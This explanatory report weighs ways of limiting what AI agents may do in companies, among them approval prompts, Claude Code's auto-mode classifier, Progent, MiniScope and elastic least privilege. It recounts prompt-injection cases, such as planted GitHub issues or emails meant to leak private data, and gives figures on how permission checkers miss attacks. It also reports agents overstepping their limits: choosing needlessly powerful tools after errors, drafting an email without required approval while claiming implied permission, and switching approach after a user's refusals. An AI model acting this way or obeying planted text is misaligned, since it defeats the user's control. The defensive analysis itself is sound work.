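The rules did worst because participants mostly declined to decide in advance. They set 114 of 140 rules to "ask", then approved two-thirds of the extra actions when prompted. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so a company can't use that feeling as evidence that its prompts work.

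Some of the extra actions were fairly harmless, and participants may have liked the idea of a lounge pass. It still counted as a failure in the study because nobody had asked for one. A company would probably also consider it a failure if the assistant spent company money on the pass.

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) asked 205 people in the US to train an imaginary assistant, which sometimes requested personal data that the task didn't require. Participants shared this data 78% of the time when they wrongly believed it was necessary, and still shared it 38% of the time when they recognised that it wasn't.

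Fatigue can't explain much of this, because the two studies took people only about 11 and 18 minutes. In Yan's experiment, people who saw 10 prompts did no better than those who saw 18. Cutting the number of prompts may be necessary, but it won't make people refuse requests that seem reasonable.

Wu, Yang and colleagues also built a model that predicted participants' decisions with 85% accuracy. It could answer routine prompts on a user's behalf, but if it learns from people who share too much, it will do the same. Salerno and colleagues similarly point out that products can treat repeated approvals as a preference when the user may just have been tired or in a hurry.

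### An automatic classifier in place of the prompts

In auto mode, Claude Code replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks actions. The classifier doesn't check file reads or edits to files inside the project. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes through a fast filter that is set to block uncertain cases. If the filter flags an action, the model evaluates it again with more reasoning before allowing or blocking it.

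The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. This prevents the agent from getting an action approved by arguing for it, and it keeps hostile text in a web page from reaching the classifier. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval.

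Auto mode became the default for individual and small-team plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), version 2.1.283 extended this to every plan. Administrators can still set a different default for the whole company.

Anthropic published error rates for an early version of the classifier:

| Test set | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
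| 10,000 real actions by its staff's agents | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Bad actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Bad actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more bad actions through. The 17% miss rate is the most relevant for an employer because it comes from real sessions, but it is based on only 52 cases, nine of them misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

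Suppose a company's agents attempt a million actions a day, and 200 of them go beyond what the employee authorised. With a miss rate of 17%, the classifier would let 34 of those through each day, or between 19 and 59 across the plausible range of miss rates. It would also block about 4,000 harmless actions. Only one block in 25 would be correct, so security staff who reviewed every block would spend most of that time on false alarms. Returning the block to the agent is more efficient, because a false alarm then usually requires only one more attempt.

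By the same arithmetic, a session of 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one block if the false-alarm rate is 0.4%. False alarms alone could therefore explain why the payroll company Gusto found blocks in about 10% of its sessions, a figure Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful.

In the experiment with planted commands, a newer version of the classifier blocked 89% of them, while the testers blocked 13.6%. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. Having a person approve everything the classifier allowed would therefore have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, but it would also have brought back all those prompts.

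Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

### When the classifier can't know what the user meant

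An independent test produced much worse results. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code and two competitors on 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and clearing out old files. In one task, the user asked to remove old experiment files but didn't say to keep colleagues' files. An agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the permission checker approved the deletion.

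Claude Code's checker allowed 13 of the 24 out-of-scope actions its agent proposed and blocked 19 of 52 legitimate ones. OpenAI's Codex allowed 78 of 84 out-of-scope actions, and Alibaba's Qwen Code allowed 28 of 35. The test is harsh, because 132 of these 143 actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so a careful person who didn't already know the rules would also have missed most of them.

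When each request included a sentence stating the limits, the checkers missed between 8% and 26% of the same actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones. Switching to a stronger model didn't help nearly as much. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one, but only because the new model refused to answer at the second stage and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

Anthropic found a similar weakness in its own tests. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed changes doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

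### What the employee's approval adds

The best argument for asking employees to approve each action is that they may know something their request left out. For example, an employee who asks an agent to delete old files knows whose files they meant. No improvement to the classifier can supply that knowledge if only the employee has it. But the approval prompt has to remind the employee of it, and a prompt that lists file paths without their owners probably won't.

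Approval prompts also record who made each decision. If Novak, an accounts clerk, approves a change to a supplier's bank details, the company can ask Novak why, and expecting that question may make Novak more careful. This only works if Novak could have judged the request. If the prompt showed only `supplier.update` and was the sixtieth of the day, Novak is responsible for something they didn't understand, and the company has learned little about how to prevent the next mistake. Adding a second approver doesn't solve this if both see the same uninformative prompt.

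Agents sometimes act without asking the employee, even when a setting requires approval. *How Agents Ask for Permission* describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, although the researchers had set that action to "Needs approval". The chatbot said that the researchers' request had implied permission. A draft does little harm, but an auditor who relied on that setting would wrongly assume that a person had approved the action.

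Refusing a prompt may also achieve less than the employee expects. One programmer told Salerno and colleagues that after several refusals, Codex stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The programmer couldn't tell whether that approach was consistent with the refusals. An employee who refuses a command can be rejecting only that method or the whole action, and the usual buttons don't distinguish between the two.

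Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. This is consistent with its finding that people miss most of the dangerous commands, because someone who sets aside ten minutes for a single deletion can review it more carefully than someone clicking through their fiftieth prompt. A company therefore has to keep important decisions separate from routine ones.

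### Asking less often and showing the effect

A company can ask employees to approve only actions that are irreversible or that send something outside the company, and leave the rest to fixed permissions and a classifier. Employees could then see few prompts, especially with an agent that mostly reads data, like the one that investigates alarms for Amazon's Kiro.

The type of action is a poor guide to whether it can be undone. A deleted file, for example, can be restored easily if it has a backup, but may be lost for good if it was the only copy. Salerno and colleagues suggest that the approval prompt say whether and how the company can undo the action. For reversible actions, Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel, with an option to undo the action afterwards.

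The approval prompt should describe the action's effect. An employee who sees "Pay £4,200 to Harrow, into an account added this morning" has a reason to phone the supplier, whereas "Allow payments.create?" gives them almost no information. The payment system should generate this description, not the agent.

Software can find out what a shell command does by running it before approval. *Shall We Approve?* describes a system that takes a snapshot of the agent's workspace, runs the command there without network access, and gives a language model a short report of what changed. If the model rejects the command, the system restores the snapshot. The researchers tested the system on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool secretly destroyed files, and on 102 copies in which the tool was harmless.

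| What the approving model saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless copies blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting the effects prevented slightly more harm than observing them, but the model still blocked most of the harmless copies because it couldn't be sure they were safe. With Claude Code's auto mode, which doesn't observe effects, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks caused harm. The gap would be smaller in ordinary work, because these tasks were designed to hide the damage from anyone who reads only the command.

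The approver in that study was a model, and people may benefit less from plain descriptions. Yan's participants saw such descriptions of each action, including the recipient or amount, and still let 40% of the extra actions through when they approved everything themselves. Anthropic's testers let 86% of the dangerous commands through, but the tasks were too different to attribute the gap to the wording of the prompts.

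Trial runs also don't work for the actions that most need an approval prompt, such as emailing a customer or paying a supplier, because these actions can't be undone. But a company can make some of them reversible for a while by delaying them. If its mail server holds an agent's messages for ten minutes and its payment system sends the agent's payments in one batch at 5 pm, Novak can review the whole list at once and cancel any payment that looks wrong.

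## Permissions that follow the task

When an employee sees an approval prompt, the agent either already has permission to act or is requesting it partway through a job. A company could instead decide at the start of each task which permissions it needs and withhold the rest. Fixed permissions make this difficult because one employee has many tasks. Permissions broad enough for all of them give the agent more access than each task needs, while permissions limited to one task prevent it from doing the next.

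Parkinson and colleagues illustrate this with a coding assistant connected to GitHub. If a programmer connects it with a "classic" token, the agent gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, and it can use them in every repository the programmer can access. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes only two tools, both read-only. The extra access is dangerous because anyone can write an issue in a public repository. In 2025, security researchers showed that an instruction planted in an issue could get an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them.

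A token that could only read that one repository would have prevented the attack. But the programmer's next task might be to fix a failing build, the automatic process that assembles and tests a program. That requires writing code, and the task after that may involve a different repository.

### How often agents choose the more powerful tool

Broad permissions would matter less if agents used only the ones they needed. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using 544 simulated tasks in areas such as business, healthcare and databases. Each task came with six tools, any of which could complete it. Three had ordinary permissions, and three had more power than the task required. For example, an agent could change an employee's reporting manager through the personnel system, which checks and logs the change, or by writing directly to the employee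 database.

The researchers made the ordinary tools fail at first with temporary errors, such as a lost connection. They then counted how often an agent used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones. Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30% of the tasks. The small open model Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 64.9%, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10%.

Most of this behaviour was a reaction to the errors. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool straight away in only five tasks. It turned to one in another 13 after one ordinary tool had failed, and in 35 after two had failed.

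In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (October 2026), Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues repeated the test on eight models and also counted agents that tried every ordinary tool once before turning to a powerful one. The table shows their results for six of the models when given no special instructions.

| Model | Powerful tool chosen first | Powerful tool used before trying all ordinary ones | Powerful tool used at any point | Task completed without one |
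|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.1% | 56.6% | 70.4% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 3.3% | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.0% | 18.6% | 62.9% | 3.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.6% | 18.0% | 87.3% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.9% | 5.7% | 16.0% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2% | 1.5% | 7.9% | 11.9% |

Kimi K2.5 looks fairly restrained on the original measure, but it used a powerful tool in 87.3% of the tasks. It never needed to, because every ordinary tool would have worked on a second attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed few tasks because it usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. This counts as a failure on the test, but many employers would prefer it to a direct edit of the employee database.

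The "six of 11" figure is less reliable than it sounds, because two of the six models scored lower when the test was repeated. DeepSeek-v3.2 fell from 31.8% to 18.6%, and Llama-3.1-8B from 55.9% to 12.9%. The two teams presented the tools in different orders and ran the models on different systems, which may explain part of the gap. All the tools were simulated, and the tested models are older than the ones companies can buy now. The finding that errors push agents towards more powerful tools is more reliable, since it appeared in both tests for most models.

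Ordinary safety training doesn't stop agents from choosing needlessly powerful tools. Yang and colleagues tested two models before and after training that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. One model's score for harmful behaviour fell from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its rate of choosing needlessly powerful tools fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. The other model's rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed directly at the problem worked better and brought Qwen3-8B's rate down to 27%. An instruction to follow least privilege also helped in the repeat test, but Qwen3.5-397B still used a powerful tool at some point in 53.5% of the tasks. A company that needs a firm limit therefore has to enforce it outside the model.

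### Progent: a rule for every tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools and checks every call against a policy. Each rule in the policy names a tool and the values the agent may give it. The program blocks any call that matches no rule.

In their main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice.

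1. A language model reads the request and writes the first policy. The agent may search for emails from Alice with the subject line the user gave, and do nothing else.
2. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent emails, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes new rules for reading recent emails, looking up the Slack account and sending Slack messages. These rules widen the policy, so they need approval.
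3. The agent looks up the account name. The model narrows the Slack rule to messages sent to that account, and the change takes effect automatically.
4. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call and tells the agent why.
5. The agent posts the summary to Slack.

The distinction between narrowing and widening has an exact definition. If A(P) is the set of all tool calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect without approval only when

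$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

Progent counts a new policy as a narrowing only if it allows no call that the old one would have blocked. It checks this with a solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. A planted instruction might lead the language model to propose a rule allowing email that the old policy blocked, but the solver would still not class that rule as a narrowing.

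Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of simulated tasks with planted instructions. On AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel, Slack and office work, Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, it cut the share from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many of their ordinary tasks as before.

These headline figures provide little evidence about the solver. Shi and colleagues approved every widening automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the distinction between narrowing and widening never stopped anything. The drop to 1.0% mainly reflects how well the language model wrote the policies. The first policy, with no later changes, already cut successful attacks to 2.5%.

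When a person reviewed each policy and each widening, no attacks succeeded. But the researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never allow payments to arbitrary recipients. Real employees are less reliable, especially once approval fatigue sets in. Only 6% of policy changes in the AgentDojo tests were widenings, which would keep the number of prompts low. Employees who make vaguer requests would probably see more prompts, because the first policy can include only what the request makes clear.

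The main tests used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, and the newest models in the other tests date from 2025. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded only 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it. The absolute benefit may therefore be smaller with current models, although cutting the attack success rate by more than 90% is still worthwhile.

Progent also needs extra calls to a language model, one to write the first policy and at least one after each tool call to decide whether the policy should change. Shi and colleagues don't report how much time or money these calls add.

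Checking the values in each call improves on common practice. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, a 2026 audit of agent frameworks (the toolkits developers use to build agents), found that the frameworks it examined controlled which tools an agent could use but didn't authorise individual calls by default. Unless the developer or the payment service adds a check, this leaves the same gap as a coarse payment scope.

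Progent can't block a harmful action that the policy allows. If an employee asks an agent to book a hotel, a hotel's own listing might contain text that persuades the agent to choose it, and the policy would allow the booking. Shi and colleagues reasonably excluded two attacks of this type from their AgentDojo tests, but a purchasing department would still want some protection against them.

### MiniScope: the smallest set of existing permissions

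Progent relies on a language model to write good rules. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by calculating permissions from the scopes that services such as Gmail and Dropbox already offer through OAuth. The agent submits a plan listing the tools it would use, and MiniScope finds the least powerful set of scopes that covers them. It then asks the user to approve any scope they haven't already granted, much as a phone asks whether an app may use the camera.

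MiniScope treats a scope as more sensitive than another if it covers more tools. In simplified form, the calculation is

$$\min \sum_s c_s x_s \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{s \text{ covers } t} x_s \geq 1 \text{ for every tool } t \text{ in the plan}$$

Here x is 1 if MiniScope requests scope s and 0 if it doesn't, and c is the scope's sensitivity. Suppose a mail service offers three scopes. "Read" covers one tool, "compose" covers drafting and sending, and "full access" covers all of these plus deleting. If sensitivity is the number of tools a scope covers, the three sensitivities are 1, 2 and 4. An agent that plans to read an email and draft a reply needs "read" and "compose", for a total of 3, which is less than the 4 for "full access". The agent still gets permission to send, though, because the service doesn't offer drafting on its own.

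Coarse scopes like this are common. *OAuthHub* (2026), a study of apps that connect to Google accounts, gives the example of Canvas, a learning platform that requests full access to a user's Google Drive but only reads files so that students can pick one to submit. MiniScope can choose well among the available scopes but can't make them finer, so an injected instruction that stays within an approved scope will succeed.

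Zhu and colleagues evaluated MiniScope on how small its permissions were, how much delay it added and how often it interrupted the user, so its results can't be compared with Progent's attack figures. They used a language model to generate requests for ten real applications because real users' requests weren't available. For comparison, they asked language models to choose the permissions. Commercial models made only 70–83% of the optimal choices and open models 20–34%, at an estimated extra cost of $0.063 per request. MiniScope's calculation added 1–7% to the running time.

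In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope required users to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on the type of user. It saves the permissions a user has already granted, so a low rate may partly reflect standing access that nobody has withdrawn.

The calculation also takes the agent's plan as given. Wei and Xiong argue that permissions can fit a plan exactly and still be excessive, because a different plan might have needed less. If a plan unnecessarily sends records to a hosted service, MiniScope will request permission to disclose them, and the user has to notice that the plan is flawed.

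There may not be a single smallest set of permissions. To find out when Novak, the accounts clerk, is meeting a supplier, an agent could read either Novak's calendar or Novak's email. Either permission is enough, and neither includes the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that the MiniScope study doesn't discuss whether its best answer is unique. Most people would consider a mailbox more sensitive than a calendar, but a count of tools doesn't reflect that difference, so someone at the company has to judge it and include it in the sensitivity figures.

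### CapScope: a limit set before the agent reads anything

Another system, CapScope, sets a ceiling on the agent's permissions for the whole task before the agent sees any outside material. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a version for a coding agent with four tools: read, write, edit and run a command. Software predicts what the task will need, checks the prediction and turns it into the ceiling. No text from the repository is available at that point, so an instruction planted there can't influence the ceiling.

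CapScope also covers delegation. An agent that hands part of the job to a second agent must state what authority the second agent should get, and that authority must fall within the ceiling. This applies the earlier rule that a chain of grants may only narrow. MiniScope leaves systems with several agents to future work. Shi and colleagues tested Progent on a group of seven agents, but they gave all seven one shared policy because the agents worked for the same user.

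Setting a permission limit before a task starts works best when the request makes clear what access the task needs. Progent's to-do list example shows the weakness of this approach, because nobody could have known that the job involved Slack before opening the email. The software would have to either grant extra access in advance, which weakens the protection, or let the agent request more later, which brings back the approval prompt.

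### Elastic least privilege: permissions with a running cost

In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed another approach, called elastic least privilege. An agent can expand its permissions during a task, but doing so incurs a penalty, and the permissions shrink back afterwards. The proposal sets three boundaries.

- The baseline is what the agent holds all the time, at no cost.
- The envelope is the most it can obtain without a change of policy. The agent's owner sets it.
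- The ceiling rules out certain actions and combinations altogether, whatever the agent is willing to pay. The company's security team sets it.

The agent gets permissions above the baseline, up to the limit of the envelope, through leases that expire after a set time. Each lease uses up part of a budget for as long as the agent holds it, and the budget refills slowly. If the budget runs out, the agent loses all permissions above the baseline. A separate program issues the credentials and tracks the budget, so the limits hold even if an attacker controls the model.

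The idea of pricing access predates language models. In 2004, JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, suggested giving intelligence staff tokens to spend on risky access. Later researchers worried about burdening people with constant small calculations. A program can compare prices at every step without getting tired. However, people could be expected to save tokens because heavy spending might attract an audit, and that prospect gives an agent no natural reason to save.

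The price depends on how powerful the permission is and how close the agent is to a forbidden combination. Parkinson and colleagues suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, which means changing settings or other people's access. The cost per minute is

$$\text{cost} = \frac{1}{1-\varphi} \times \sum_g h_g w_g$$

where w is the weight of each leased permission and h is a surcharge for repeated requests, which starts at 1 and fades over time. φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the agent has already assembled. The example uses the rule of two, which forbids combining outsiders' text, sensitive data and a way to change or send something. With one of the three properties, φ is 1/3 and the multiplier is 1.5. With two, the multiplier is 3. The ceiling blocks the third outright.

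### The GitHub task, minute by minute

Suppose the programmer owns one public repository and 48 private ones, and contributes to another public repository. The agent's baseline is to read issues in the two public repositories. Summarising those issues adds nothing to that baseline, but it exposes the agent to outsiders' text, so the multiplier starts at 1.5.

The programmer then asks the agent to repair a failing build in the public repository.

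| Minute | What the agent does | Leased permissions | Multiplier | Cost per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–46 | Reads the code to find the fault | Read (weight 1) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 46–52 | Writes and submits the repair | Read and write (weights 1 and 3) | 3 | 14 |
| 52 | Gives up both permissions | None | 3 | 0 |

The multiplier doubles at minute 46 because writing to a public repository can send information out. Without the surcharge for repeated requests, the total would be 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. The write request comes six minutes after the read request, so the surcharge raises the write permission's weight by about 22% and the total to 14.

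The whole job uses 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units. Requesting both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 20 × 12 = 240 units and kept write access open more than three times as long. The agent's budget of 600 units, which refills by five a minute, would cover either. The difference is meant to encourage the agent to read first and request write access only once it has identified what to change.

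The same settings limit an attack. At minute 90, in a new session, the agent summarises issues in the other public repository, and one of them contains an instruction to collect the programmer's private code and publish it. The agent obeys and leases one private repository a minute. Each request raises the surcharge, so the total rate climbs from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute. At minute 96 the agent tries to publish, but the ceiling blocks this because it would complete the forbidden combination. By minute 100 the agent has too few units left to lease a ninth repository. The owner then receives a single request for 22 private repositories during a task that should only have summarised issues, which is much easier to recognise as an attack than 22 separate prompts.

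The ceiling prevents the leak here, while the budget only limits how much private code the agent can read. The difference matters when harm takes only seconds. In any one hour, the agent can use at most 900 units, made up of the full budget of 600 plus 300 from refills. Before multipliers, that is enough for write access to five repositories for the whole hour, and an agent could ruin all five in the first minute. Parkinson and colleagues accept this and recommend putting irreversible actions under the ceiling or requiring approval for each use.

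The ceiling can also prevent legitimate work. Suppose the build fails because of a library in one of the private repositories. The agent has read public issues, needs to read private code and then has to write to a public repository, so the ceiling blocks the last step. Giving up access to the private repository first doesn't help, because the agent may still remember what it read. The programmer would need an exception from the owner or a trusted way to pass a cleaned-up result to a new session.

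### What has and hasn't been tested

Elastic least privilege is a concept with no reported trials. The minute-by-minute figures come from a short simulation whose settings Parkinson and colleagues chose to make the mechanism visible. The figures don't show that a real agent would read before writing to save 147 units.

The follow-up by Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tests part of the idea. They added a label such as "administer, cost 9/10" to each tool's description. This made seven of the eight models less likely to turn to a powerful tool early, by as much as 19.3 percentage points. Labels in the same format that gave response times instead didn't have this effect, so the content of the labels mattered.

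But the labels mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. In one task, Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article. Without labels, it tried one ordinary tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools before using the same powerful one. When the researchers added an instruction to prefer low privileges and retry, the model called the first ordinary tool again, and the call succeeded. Together, the labels and the instruction raised the share of all tasks that this model completed without a powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%.

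That is a large improvement for a few words of text, and a company could add such labels this week. But the result also shows that labels alone probably won't change behaviour enough. The labels in the test were fixed, and nothing happened to an agent that ignored them. A test with an enforced budget, where an agent loses its permissions when the budget runs out, might give different results.

The guarantees also assume that the agent can act only through the program that issues the leases. A tool with its own administrator key would bypass both the budget and the ceiling.

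### Wrong estimates and false denials

Each of these designs depends on an estimate of what the task needs. If the estimate is too wide, the agent gets unnecessary access, though usually less than a fixed grant would give it. An estimate that is too narrow blocks legitimate work, and even a low error rate can affect many jobs. If a system wrongly blocks 1% of an agent's calls, about 26% of 30-call jobs will have at least one false denial.

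How the agent responds to a false denial also matters. In the tool-choice experiments, most models reacted to an error by choosing a more powerful tool, and a wrongly blocked call may look much like an error. Progent's standard message even includes an invitation to try other tools. This is safe as long as Progent checks those tools too. But if the agent can bypass the check, for example through a browser where the employee is already logged in, a false denial could lead it to do so. The experiments used temporary faults, not refusals, so nobody has measured how often this would happen.

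An outsider can also manipulate the request from which the system derives the scope. Shi and colleagues assume that the user's request is trustworthy, but employees often forward an email with a note such as "please deal with this". If Novak does this with a supplier's message that asks for a change of bank details, a system that treats the whole text as Novak's request will write a policy that allows the change. Zhu and colleagues rightly trust the user's instructions but not material pasted in with them. But the software needs a reliable way to tell which words are Novak's, such as a separate box for attachments and forwarded text.

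A dishonest employee can get dangerous permissions simply by assigning a task that requires them. If the employee asks an agent to delete a customer database, the task scope will include deletion. Task-scoped permissions therefore have to stay within the limits of the employee's own role, and serious actions still need a second approver.

### Who writes the limits for thousands of jobs

A company with 10,000 employees can't write a policy for every task, and most managers couldn't write one in Progent's rule language. It also can't leave every permission decision to a model that reads each request, because someone has to decide what the model may never allow.

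*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes that people set a ceiling for each role, software classify each task and grant only what that type of task needs, and company policy forbid certain combinations. Noyan's scheme has 15 types of permission, so a company with 300 roles would need to make 4,500 yes-or-no decisions. That would take a small team a few weeks, whereas a review of 10,000 agents might involve half a million grants. However, the scheme needs fewer decisions because its permission types are coarse, and they can't express a limit such as "up to £2,000, to existing suppliers only".

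Noyan tested whether invented tasks could reveal mistakes in such a policy before employees do. A model generated 600 tasks for a company with several departments, and each was labeled with the permissions it required. Rounds of revision reduced violations of the role ceilings from 46 to three. A real company could copy the exercise cheaply. But Noyan revised the tasks and the policy together, so some of the improvement may come from changing tasks to suit the policy. The result also doesn't show how well the classifier would work, as Noyan acknowledges.

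Progent lets a company set rules that override those written for each task, so no task policy can allow what the company forbids. The company's permissions also override task policies, which is easier to overlook. If the security team cuts down on approval prompts by letting all agents read all shared files, no task policy can restrict that access.

Someone also has to classify the tools. For the labelling experiment, a language model rated 3,264 tools as reading, writing or administering. An independent person checked 150 of the ratings and agreed with 82%. In 20 of the 27 disagreements, the person chose "administer" where the final label was "write". Under elastic least privilege, each such mistake would lower the penalty for a powerful permission from 9 to 3. A company could have a person check only the tools rated "write", since most of the serious mistakes were in that group.

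Noyan's design can also run in an observe-only mode that records requests that don't fit the task but blocks nothing. A company could run any of these systems that way for a month with one department, then ask the employees which of the recorded requests were legitimate. Their answers would give the false-denial rate before the system blocked anyone's work. Requests that the policy wrongly allows wouldn't be recorded, so the security team would also have to submit test requests that the policy should refuse.

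## What governments and OpenAI advise companies to do

A security team that has to set ceilings for hundreds of roles can start from published advice. On 1 May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced joint guidance on agents, written with five other government agencies. OpenAI, which sells agents to companies, published its own guide in August. The guides mostly agree on which controls to build, but they disagree about what agents should do until those controls are in place.

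### Five groups of risk

The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with CISA, the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of the UK, Canada and New Zealand. The document sorts the risks of agents into five groups.

| Group | What goes wrong | One of the agencies' examples |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or someone steals its identity | A calendar bot can see everyone's meetings, not just those of the person asking |
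| Design and configuration | Software checks permissions only at start-up, or nothing separates one agent from the next | A support agent keeps relying on an old authorisation after an attacker has compromised one of its components |
| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in a harmful way, or follows a malicious request | An agent told to maximise uptime turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
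| Structural | Errors spread between connected agents and tools | Agents keep handing tasks to each other until the system is overloaded, then accept each other's false outputs |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell which decision caused the harm | Several agents approve a payment together, and scattered logs don't show which one got it wrong |

The grouping is a poor guide to remedies. Under behaviour, for example, the agencies describe an agent that installs software updates and can write anywhere on the company's computers. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs, although the insider isn't in the IT group allowed to delete them. A better-behaved model might have refused, but the company could also have denied the agent access to the logs or had the system check the insider's permissions.

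### The procurement agent

The agencies' main example of a privilege risk is an agent that handles purchase approvals and correspondence with suppliers. To avoid friction, its company gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's excessive privileges. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action.

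The agencies call this a confused deputy, but the example combines two attacks that need separate fixes. In the first, the attacker sends the agent carefully worded requests, which it carries out. To stop that, the payment system has to check whose request the agent is acting on. In the second, the compromised tool already has the agent's authority, so the attacker doesn't need to persuade the agent. To stop that, the company would have to give the tool its own, narrower credentials.

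The example is invented, so it can't show how common such attacks are, but it describes a believable sequence of small decisions, each of which saves somebody time.

### What the agencies ask for

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise companies to give every agent its own identity and cryptographic keys. They also advise keeping a registry of approved agents, regularly comparing it with the agents that are running, and refusing access to any agent or key that isn't listed. If the service checks the registry, this would catch an agent that a marketing manager connected through a consent screen, but not one working in the manager's open browser session, because that agent presents no key.

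The agencies recommend giving each agent only the privileges its task requires, and using temporary credentials for high-impact actions. A central system should check every request as it arrives. Agents shouldn't be able to change their own privileges or write to logs. They should delegate privileges without approval only if the grant has an expiry time and the system records the delegation chain.

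The agencies say the people who design or run the system should decide when an agent needs a human's permission, never the agent. A person should approve high-impact actions in advance, such as system resets, deleting critical records and "network egress" (sending data out of the company's network). Requests to delete logs should wait until someone has reviewed them.

Read literally, the egress rule would require approval for every web search. A company could instead approve a list of destinations once and ask a person only about new ones. The agencies don't discuss how too many prompts affect the people answering them, a serious gap given how many dangerous commands Anthropic's testers approved.

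The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does discuss it in *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026. The post compares agents that prompt users too often to "MFA bombing", in which criminals send login requests to someone's phone until the person approves one. It also warns that the MCP standard lets agents ask users for further input, and an agent that gets a password this way can impersonate the user. NIST mentions having people approve a "flight plan" of the agent's actions as one remedy. That fits the earlier finding that Claude Code users reject whole plans far more often than single actions.

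### Low-risk tasks only

The agencies' most restrictive advice is that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They also suggest considering other solutions, such as dropping a low-value process instead of automating it.

They don't define "low-risk", and a strict reading would rule out most of what employees want from a personal agent. An agent couldn't sort email, because almost any mailbox contains something sensitive, and it couldn't pay a £4,200 invoice for Novak, the accounts clerk. It could still book meeting rooms or summarise public reports.

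This limit is hard to reconcile with the rest of the guidance, in which the agencies recommend temporary credentials for privileged actions and human approval for high-stakes ones. An agent restricted to low-risk tasks would have little use for either. The agencies conclude by telling organisations to begin with low-risk tasks, which implies that riskier ones may follow. They probably intend the limit to apply until standards and tests improve, with the other controls as a backstop. They also say human oversight should keep an agent approved for low-risk work from moving into riskier work by itself. The inconsistency may also reflect a compromise among the text's six authors.

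The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise caution because nobody can test agents well enough yet. They say existing tests only partly reproduce real conditions, and small changes in wording can alter the results. They describe reliable validation as "nearly impossible" where such gaps hide critical problems. Repeated tests of the same model's tool choices vary widely, which supports their view.

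### OpenAI's task tokens and "maximum completed effect"

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) doesn't tell companies to restrict agents to low-risk tasks. OpenAI wrote it for security chiefs who are introducing agents across a company. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that adoption, but much of the guide's advice would make agents slower and more expensive to deploy.

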